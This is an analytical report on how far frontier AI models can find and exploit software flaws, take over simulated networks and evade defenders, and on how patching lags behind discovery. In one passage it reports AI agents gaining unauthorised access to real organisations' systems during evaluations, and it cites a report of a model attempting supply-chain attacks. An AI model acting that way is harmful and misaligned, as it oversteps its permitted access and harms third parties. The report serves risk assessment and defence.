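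An attacker who has her own copy of the software has better odds than this multiplication suggests, because she can practise on one layer at a time and keep whatever works. With five tries at each 50% layer, she has a 97% chance of passing any one layer and a 91% chance of passing all three. If she had to start again from the first layer after every failure, five tries would give her only a 49% chance. But practice helps only if she fails through bad luck, not because the problem is beyond her ability.

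Defensive layers are not fully independent. One kernel flaw that sandboxed code can reach may get an attacker past both the process sandbox and the kernel, so she may need fewer flaws than there are layers.

### A small engine and a large one

In January 2026, Heelan tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against a small program with many mitigations, the JavaScript interpreter QuickJS. He gave them a zero-day in QuickJS and set six scenarios with different mitigations and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits, all for the same flaw. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, usually in less than an hour each.

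In the hardest scenario, Heelan turned on address shuffling, several other memory protections and a sandbox that prevented the interpreter from starting other programs. He also removed the interpreter's functions for using files. GPT-5.2 still wrote a file to the disk. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50. With the three runs alongside it, the total cost was about $150.

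The agents used known gaps in these mitigations, as human exploit writers do, and did not find a general way to defeat any of them. QuickJS is about a tenth the size of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan said nobody could be certain the results would carry over to those engines until someone tried.

Anthropic's comparison of two models on Firefox 147 came closer to testing a hard target. Wiblin reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, though several of these may use the same flaw. The figures are good evidence of a large difference between the models. However, Wiblin does not give the number of attempts or say which mitigations were in force, so the figures are poor evidence of how often either model could take over a Firefox user's computer.

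The conditions are much clearer in the test by Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8 and left on all the mitigations that the engine has in normal use. Each model received a description of the flaw and the code of the repair, which shows where the mistake was. The test therefore measures exploiting and leaves out finding. A model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. (A turn is one round of thinking and one action.)

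Lee and Brumley divided the path to a full exploit into 16 capabilities and checked each automatically, using random values that a model could not guess. For six of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | Gained some access outside it | Ran its own code |
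|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reaches the faulty code almost every time, so the first stage no longer separates them, but the differences grow with each later stage. Mythos Preview triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but it got some access outside the engine's sandbox on ten times as many. From one stage to the next, Mythos Preview advanced on 90%, 95%, 60% and 86% of the remaining flaws, which multiplies to 44%, or 18 of 41. It failed most often at the engine's sandbox.

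Changing the harness did not make up for the difference in skill. When Lee and Brumley had their program prompt the models to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but it still never ran its own code. It succeeded on only one flaw when they used OpenAI's own command-line tool. The weaker models also stopped making progress with very different amounts of their budget left, which suggests more turns would not have helped them much.

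Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar costs per exploited flaw. Mythos Preview's runs averaged about $204 each, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. GPT-5.5's runs with the command-line tool cost about $10 each, or about $1,200 in total for its one success. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, but as in the Windows kernel test, an attacker who can use any flaw might do about as well for the same money with the cheaper model.

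Lee and Brumley tested V8 on its own, without the rest of Chrome. In the full browser, an attacker who fully succeeded at this test would still be inside the process sandbox. If we assume, purely for illustration, that Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of escaping that sandbox and then a 50% chance of compromising the kernel, its 44% success rate would fall to 11%.

### The same flaws with and without mitigations

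Wang and colleagues measured the effect of mitigations more directly. Of their 898 flaws, 520 were in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. They gave each model a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the fix. The model had one two-hour attempt to run unauthorized code. The researchers first tested the models with the standard mitigations off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

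| Model | Exploited the assigned flaw, mitigations off | Same tasks, mitigations on | Got in by any flaw, mitigations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Mitigations stopped most of the exploits and widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview went from 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 to 2.1 times as many, and from about three times as many as GPT-5.4 to 15 times as many. The four weakest models went from 38 successes in total to none. This is the pattern to expect from hardening in general if the counter-argument is right, although here the defenders only added protections and did not fix any flaws.

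The last column supports the abundance argument. Models often got in through a different flaw from the one Wang and colleagues had assigned, usually a more useful one nearby. An attacker would not care which flaw she used, and when any flaw counts, the best two models were close to equal against unprotected software with many flaws, with GPT-5.5 just behind Mythos Preview. The researchers did not publish the same count with mitigations on.

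The drop in the middle column probably overstates the effect of mitigations somewhat, because a model that solved a task once might have failed a second attempt under the same conditions. Some of the low scores reflect effort as well as skill, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was unusable and gave up.

Which model leads also depends on the target. In V8, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes after the mitigations were turned on, while GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27. In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 led with 8 successes to Mythos Preview's 3.

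With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% (17 of 185) of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench used flaws that were known or strongly suspected to allow an attacker to run code, supplied the repair, and allowed three runs. ExploitGym included many flaws that may not allow an attacker to run code. The success rate therefore depends partly on how the flaws were chosen.

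Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per flaw, with mitigations off. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within half an hour. Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours and reached no clear plateau. Heelan's prediction that token budgets will replace human skill as the limit on attackers fits Mythos Preview in this test, but not Opus 4.6, which gained little from the remaining five and a half hours.

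### The Linux kernel

OpenAI's October search of Linux tested exploitation on a larger scale. After GPT-6 Cyber's agents had triggered 1,724 flaws, other agents tried to use the most promising ones to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. The machines ran a common Linux distribution with its standard mitigations on. According to Help Net Security, the agents produced 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI grouped those with the same cause. They also wrote 291 demonstrations that leaked protected information.

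That is 55% of the flaws the agents had triggered. They did not try to exploit every flaw, so an attacker may be able to exploit a larger share. OpenAI's researchers also noticed ten techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they asked had seen before. In January, Heelan's agents had used only known gaps.

These are OpenAI's own results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that independent verification is limited and that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Linux developers have repaired some of the flaws, which confirms that those were real, but not that every exploit works.

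The number of such exploits has risen steeply across models. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports 24 for GPT-5.5-Cyber, while a newer OpenAI model produced 166 in July.

For an attacker with an account on one unpatched Linux machine, however, more skill may have stopped helping well before October. She needs only one exploit that works on that machine, and 947 more give her no further control over it. OpenAI advises people to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system can take full control of it. Extra exploits matter more over time, because developers can repair 24 flaws quickly, but an attacker with hundreds will still have some left.

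A hardened kernel was more resistant, but how much more is unclear. OpenAI also ran its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people to break into a Linux kernel with extra mitigations and less exposed code. In 112 hours, the agents produced 21 exploits that gave full control. Google had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind from all entrants in 2026. The run cost $32,936, or about $1,570 per exploit, compared with about $1,280 on the ordinary system. If the two figures cover the same work, hardening greatly reduced the number of exploits but raised the cost of each by less than a quarter, which would matter little to an attacker who needs only one.

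These results cannot directly replace the kernel's 50% in the chain above, because OpenAI's agents examined code that an ordinary user can reach, and a program inside a browser's sandbox can reach less of the kernel. OpenAI recommends additional sandboxes for this reason.

### Full scores and false ceilings

Before ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared, the best models seemed about equally good at hacking on the usual tests. They scored close to the maximum on two of these tests, Cybench and CyberGym.

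Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. A solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Epoch AI says that Mythos Preview essentially saturated the test.

*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. A model gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it, but not build an attack. The highest possible score is below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make clear that crashes from other flaws don't count. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have practically reached the limit.

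These scores were a poor guide to results on the harder tests. Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 74% of the flaws in CyberGym. ExploitGym includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs, most of them from the same collection as CyberGym's, and Opus 4.6 exploited only 12 of them. Mythos Preview exploited 107. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reports that the later of two versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored only slightly higher than the earlier one on CyberGym (85.6% compared with 81.8%) but much higher on ExploitGym (39.5% compared with 25.95%).

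A simple formula explains the pattern. Suppose a model's ability is *C*, a test's difficulty is *D*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability matches a test's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. On a test that is four units too easy, the same gain raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which looks like a ceiling even though the model has improved just as much. Scores change just as little when a test is far too hard. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, models scored close to zero until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

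Epoch AI dealt with this problem by combining about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, into a single index. Such indices usually estimate both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so models that have all mastered the easy tests can still be ranked by their results on the hard ones. The index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

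Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws. It said some people had thought the model no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on saturated tests, and because some results came from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5. As the interval shows, the size of the lead is much less certain than its existence. The lead in months means that Mythos Preview scored in April what the earlier trend predicted for about November. It doesn't measure how many systems a model can break into. Much of the jump came from a few tests, including ExploitGym with the mitigations off.

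AI models are already approaching the highest possible scores on the newer tests. IBTimes Australia reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that probably only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all. If the highest achievable score is 65%, GPT-6 Cyber has reached about three-quarters of it. GPT-6 Cyber also completed 95% of the tasks on a new test called RemoteExploitBench, according to Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište*. Scores from different announcements may not be comparable. GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1% is lower than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5%, possibly because OpenAI had changed the test conditions.

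### Fully patched, hardened targets

The success rates above come from tests that used known flaws, targeted a single layer, or gave the attacker an account from the start. An attack on a fully patched phone or browser needs unknown flaws in every layer that matters, and exploits for them that work together. The only public evidence that AI can do this is a few reported successes.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. OpenAI says its researchers used its specialised security models to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could chain to escape the engine's sandbox.

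The most relevant case is a test of GPT-6 Astra, the model from which OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that human experts supervised the test but could not suggest ideas or direct the work. The model found several zero-days in a browser and chained them to run code outside the sandbox, which took 29 hours. The testers then noticed that this build lacked some of the usual mitigations, and the model adapted its exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened kernel from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

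If this account is accurate, the normal mitigations in at least one current browser did not stop the model. The account also shows that a missing mitigation can easily make an attack look stronger than it is, although restoring the mitigations here only delayed the model. OpenAI is withholding the products' names, so outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were or repeat the test. A single success also doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or against how many browsers.

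Phones are the largest gap in these tests. ExploitGym has no flaws from iOS, Android or Windows, and ExploitBench covers only one browser engine. Wiblin doubted whether Mythos Preview could break into an up-to-date iPhone, and that question therefore remains open for its successors. It also remains open whether they could attack a hardened server remotely without an account, which Mythos Preview tried on Linux and failed to do.

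In January, Heelan asked AI companies to publish how many tokens they had used attacking real, hard targets with unknown flaws, and how many exploits resulted, even if there were none. OpenAI has since published the cost and the number of exploits for the Linux kernel. For Firefox, the public figure for GPT-6 Cyber is 81 high-severity flaws, and there is no count of working exploits. Comparable figures for complete attacks on browsers or phones, including failed attempts, would show whether better models still improve results there.

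## Taking over whole networks, with and without software flaws

An intruder who has taken over one laptop may be able to take control of the rest of the network without exploiting any more software flaws, and many intruders get in without exploiting any. Even if AI found and repaired every flaw in a company's software, attackers would still have ways into its network.

### How attackers get in

The best-known figures on how attackers get in are in the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, the American telecommunications company. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). For the first time in the report's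 19 years, this was more common than using stolen credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* puts stolen credentials at 13%, down from 22%, partly because Verizon now counts "pretexting" separately. In pretexting, an attacker uses a false story to persuade someone to help.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a similar share, with 32% of its cases beginning with software flaws (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Another 9% began with stolen credentials, according to SecurityWeek. Two other security companies, Palo Alto Networks (*Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity*) and Sophos (*Nowhere, man*, 2026), report a smaller share for flaws, and a third, Rapid7 (2026), reports a larger one.

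| Source | Cases from | Entry through software flaws | Some other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | first quarter of 2026 | 38% | |
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | 2025 | 32% | voice phishing 11%, an earlier intrusion 10%, email phishing 6% |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | stolen credentials 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2026 report | 22% | stolen credentials, deception and similar methods 65% |
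| Sophos | November 2024 to October 2025 | 16% | stolen or guessed credentials, phishing and similar methods 67% |

The companies serve different customers and count differently. Sophos drew 84% of its cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. In 42% of all its cases, it knew only that the attackers had valid credentials, often because logs were missing. Attackers may have obtained some of those credentials by exploiting a flaw. In the same quarter that Rapid7 found flaws to be the most common route, Cisco Talos found phishing to be the most common, accounting for over a third of the cases where it could identify the route.

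On these figures, flawless code would have closed the route attackers used in a sixth to two-fifths of cases. It would have prevented fewer breaches than that, because some of those attackers would have found another way in. The share of cases that begin with software flaws may have grown since, because most of the data predates the AI models that are best at finding flaws.

Fewer flaws would also limit what an intruder can do with a stolen password. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database server. Someone with a restricted, read-only account could exploit the flaw to run commands on the server. The model also found a flaw in fully updated phones from a major manufacturer that let a malicious app read, change and delete other apps'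 files. The attacker would still have to get the app onto the phone, perhaps by deceiving the owner.

### Ways in that need no flaw

An attacker can buy a working password. Some criminals collect passwords with malware called infostealers, and others, called initial access brokers, package and sell them. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, regularly buy them. Help Net Security reports that half of the ransomware victims whose passwords had leaked before the attack had them leak within the previous 95 days. In 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers used access from an earlier intrusion, twice the share of the year before. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a bought password much less useful, but Sophos found that this requirement was missing in 59% of its cases.

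Attackers also deceive staff, increasingly by telephone. Kutscher describes groups that call a company's IT help desk to get around the second proof of identity. Mandiant also investigates North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities, so the company gives them accounts.

Suppliers were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 30% a year earlier. These breaches overlap with the 31% that began with flaws, because some exploited flaws in a supplier's product. In other cases, the attackers broke into a supplier that stored the company's data or had a connection to its network. If a company has 20 such suppliers, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of a breach that reaches its customers, the company has a 33% chance of at least one such breach each year, however good its own code is.

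An intruder who is already inside a network can exploit a bad setting instead of a software flaw. Most large companies manage accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. Kutscher reports that attackers use badly configured templates for its digital certificates to create administrator accounts. Repairing the code would not help, because the software is doing what its settings allow.

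The abundance argument is therefore more convincing for ways into a network than for software flaws. If anyone can cheaply buy a password that a company accepts, an exceptional hacker has no advantage over a mediocre one in getting in. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study how attackers use AI, and found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. In 2025, then, attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. Skill matters more at companies that have closed the easy routes, and it may also matter once an attacker is inside.

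### From a foothold to the whole network

AISI's simulated networks test what an attacker can do after breaking in. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to take it over fully. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

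AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs machinery. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

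Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would finish it three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in another quarter. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the newer version really was better.

The chance of completing a network attack is the product of the chances of success at each step, as with an exploit chain. If every step were equally hard and the model could not retry, it would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, it would finish only about 3% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and allow retries, but the calculation shows how two models that look almost equal on single tasks can differ widely over a whole network.

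AISI found that larger token budgets disproportionately helped recent, more capable models, which would probably have continued to improve beyond the limit of 100 million tokens. Skill and spending therefore reinforce each other here, and a weaker model can't catch up simply by spending more. Each attempt cost about $12,500, so Mythos Preview's success rate in April implies a cost of about $42,000 per takeover. If the newer version cost the same to run, its cost per takeover was about $21,000. For comparison, the median ransomware payment in Verizon's data was about $140,000, though 69% of victims paid nothing.

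### How fast the tests become too easy

Because it has only two ranges, AISI estimates the pace of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or attacking a website. It first establishes how long each task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

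In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another research group, Lyptus Research, estimated a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

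These estimates have several weaknesses:

- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.
- Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12.
- The models had only 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do. Without that limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all.

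Leaving out any one model moves the estimate only from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so this collection of tasks can no longer show whether skill is levelling off. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into a larger share of networks that a model can take over.

### Scenarios with staff and alarms

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is a harder test of complete operations. It uses simulated companies based on real incidents, with internal websites, old systems and bad settings. Monitoring tools respond to what the attacker does. Simulated employees differ in how wary they are of deception, and in some scenarios the model has to pick out a password from a recording of a meeting. The test covers several of the ways into a network that don't require a software flaw.

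Epoch AI collected the results AI companies had published and confirmed with Irregular that they were comparable. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its attempts, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. The difference between the two Mythos models is small enough that chance could partly explain it, but the test still clearly separates strong models from weak ones.

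Irregular's single tasks no longer do this. On tasks that involve attacking networks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 98% of the time and GPT-5.5 100%. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 28% of attempts at the complete scenarios. It solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, so its success rate on those seven was about 44%. A model that can do every part of an attack may still be bad at choosing the next step or recovering from its own mistakes.

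GPT-6 Astra is the newest model with results from Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol on a test called FrontierCyber. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but still failed at 62% of them. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the targets as real phones, databases, online services and networks, with their normal defences and no planted flaws. During tests in 2026, AI agents also gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, including three that Anthropic identified in a review of its own evaluations.

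### Whether AI has nearly solved one part of hacking

The gap between single tasks and complete operations fits an argument that AI has nearly solved vulnerability research but not cyber work in general. A human researcher can't trace every path through a large program, so much of her skill is sensing which parts look suspicious. A model that is worse at choosing where to look can make up for it by following far more paths. Wrong leads do little harm, and the model can test a suspicion within minutes. Mistakes do far more harm inside another company's live network. Defending a company also involves trade-offs that no automatic test can settle, such as how much inconvenience its staff will accept.

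The claim that AI has nearly solved vulnerability research is too strong. If it were true, GPT-6 Sol would not have found six to nine times as many flaws in the Windows kernel as each open-weight model. The claim about other cyber work is better supported, but it may not stay true for long, because Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved in about a month. OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber risk doesn't settle whether that claim still holds, since a model can qualify through zero-day exploits alone.

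A ceiling on finding software flaws would also matter less if most breaches begin in other ways. In that case, attackers would still have much to gain from skill at deception, planning and staying hidden, even if AI had completely mastered vulnerability research.

### When defenders are watching

Nobody defended AISI's ranges, so how models would perform against well-defended networks is still unknown. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop being useful for telling the best models apart, and it is building new ones with monitoring and real-time response.

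There is some evidence that models are worse at staying hidden than at attacking. On Irregular's single tasks that test avoiding detection, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 56% of the time and GPT-5.5 54%, far below their scores for attacking networks. Irregular also found GPT-5.6 Sol weak at hiding its operations and at making quick decisions. An older test, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), found that models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time.

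In a simple model, the benefit of better stealth levels off much earlier against poorly monitored companies than against well-monitored ones. Suppose an attack takes 32 actions and defenders have an independent chance *d* of noticing each one. The attacker stays unnoticed with probability (1 − *d*)^32. If *d* is 5%, that probability is 19%, and halving *d* through better stealth raises it to 44%. At a company that hardly monitors its network, *d* might be 0.1%. The attacker then goes unnoticed 97% of the time, and halving *d* adds less than two percentage points.

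Defenders also have to respond before the attacker finishes. In Sophos' cases, attackers typically tried to reach Active Directory 3.4 hours after getting in, while the median intrusion lasted three days. When they stole data, they did so just under two hours before anyone detected the attack, so greater speed would have gained them little. Speed matters more against a company that can react within an hour or two. In the fastest attacks that Palo Alto Networks investigated, 72 minutes passed between entry and the theft of data.

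Spies, by contrast, want to stay in a network for as long as possible. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated lasted 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Kutscher describes espionage groups that hide in routers and similar devices, which usually cannot run monitoring software. One of their tools, BRICKSTORM, has stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find BRICKSTORM, they have no record of how the attackers got in. Skill helps these groups a great deal, though part of that skill is knowing which parts of a network nobody monitors.

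Live defence can also create a ceiling, because an attacker can't work out what she can't observe. Suppose defenders scatter false passwords around the network that set off an alarm when used, and one password in five is false. If an attacker needs three passwords and can't tell the false ones from the real ones, she has about a 51% chance of avoiding the alarm, however skilled she is. A better attacker might need fewer passwords or spot a clue that gives the false ones away, so the ceiling holds only if the deception is good. She also can't practise on a copy of the network, as she could on a copy of a browser.

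An attacker with a large budget might overwhelm the defenders instead of hiding from them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* warns that cheap AI attacks could produce more alerts than human analysts can check. Sophos, however, expects unskilled attackers using AI to make noise that gives defenders an opportunity. Irregular's prediction is more likely to be right for companies where people check each alert by hand, and Sophos's for companies that can automatically cut off a suspicious account or machine.

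## Getting repairs onto the machines people use

Even a company that guards its network well runs software that other people wrote. When someone finds a flaw in that software, the company stays exposed until the maker fixes the code and the company installs the new version. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the steps that follow, so the latest source code can have far fewer flaws than the copies people run.

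### From report to installation

Before a fix reaches a computer, people have to report the flaw, confirm it, repair it, test the repair, release a new version and install it.

Whoever finds a flaw usually reports it privately. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so users have time to update. Sometimes the details leak earlier. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in November a leak forced the security firm Calif to publish Java4Shell, a serious flaw in Java, ahead of schedule. The same thing had happened a month earlier with a flaw the firm had found in PHP.

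Confirming a report takes an expert's time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that anyone can easily prompt an AI model to produce a plausible but wrong report, while checking it is slow and laborious. Reports became much more accurate in 2026, but someone still has to read them, and that work wore out curl's maintainers.

AI can also draft the repair. OpenAI included proposed fixes with its reports on Firefox and on 304 serious flaws in Linux, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. But a maintainer has to decide whether a proposed fix removes the flaw, and AI has increased that work too. In mid-November, Mozilla began requiring most outside contributors to get permission before sending a fix, partly because unexpected changes were overloading its reviewers, as Root.cz's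 *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu* reports.

Developers then test the repair, since it can break something else or introduce a new flaw. Many companies test it again before installing it, and some have to wait until they can safely shut a system down.

Releasing a fix is simple for a program with one maker and one update channel, but Java runs inside many other products. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes for Java4Shell the same afternoon Calif disclosed the flaw. Hackaday notes that people then had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including inside every container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The tools companies use to find vulnerable components don't detect this flaw, so a company may not know which of its packages still contain it.

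### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

Suppose a team learns of 60 flaws a month and can fix 40. Its backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year, however many flaws the program has. If the program had exactly 720 flaws, searchers would have found them all by the end of that year, as the exhaustion argument predicts, but the team would need another six months to fix the remaining 240.

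*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, June 2026) generalises this example with a mathematical model of how much AI can speed up discovery before a backlog starts to grow. The limit is the team's monthly repair capacity divided by the number of real flaws that reached it each month before AI. If the team can fix 40 flaws a month and used to receive 20, the limit is a doubling. In the example, AI triples the pace of discovery to 60 flaws a month, so the backlog grows.

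The model also includes new flaws. Faster discovery first causes a surge of flaws to fix as searchers find the old ones. After that, flaws reach the team at about the rate programmers add them, minus those programmers remove by accident or by deleting code. The team in the example eventually clears its backlog if programmers add 30 flaws a month, but if they add 50, it never does unless it gets faster.

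A long backlog does little harm if the dangerous flaws don't have to wait. If ten of the 60 monthly flaws are serious and the team always fixes those ten first, the 240 flaws left over after a year are all minor. Faghani argues that overload makes this sorting worse. In his model, the quality of sorting is

*Q* = 1 / (1 + γ(*L* − 1))

when *L*, the number of arriving flaws divided by the number the team can properly assess, is above 1. The constant γ measures how badly overload affects the team. If γ is 1 and three times as many flaws arrive as the team can assess, *Q* falls to a third, and the model triples the danger from each flaw that is waiting.

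Faghani also calculates how long attackers can use a flaw, which is the time defenders take to repair it minus the time attackers take to build a reliable exploit. If repair takes 60 days and an exploit takes 30, attackers have 30 days. If AI shortens exploit development to two days, they have 58. An AI that needs only an hour would add less than two more days. The gain from writing exploits faster therefore has a ceiling, set by how long defenders take to repair the flaw.

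This part of the model overstates the danger when only the defender knows about a flaw. Finding a flaw and not fixing it is no worse than never finding it, unless attackers also find it or the report leaks. The danger from a backlog of unfixed flaws therefore depends on how much the flaws attackers find overlap with those defenders find.

Faghani simulated an organisation with 260 connected systems, a few of which had many connections, and made discovery eight times as fast. He scored how many important systems attackers compromised. The score was 0.66 when he doubled repair capacity, 0.83 when he weakened the connections between systems by 60%, and 0.62 when he did both. The paper's abstract says that separating systems can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair does in such networks, but in these results the score was lower with doubled repair capacity than with weakened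 connections. The simulated organisations were invented, so a real company can't use the results to choose between the two measures.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for repairing important software with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, and no longer on how fast they could find them.

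The most detailed figures cover a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity. The maintainers had patched 75 of these, and 65 of the 75 had public advisories. Another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity were waiting for Anthropic to report them, compared with about 455 waiting for a patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

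The figures for flaws of every severity show how the queue developed. The May counts of reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the public dashboard. The November counts come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
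| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

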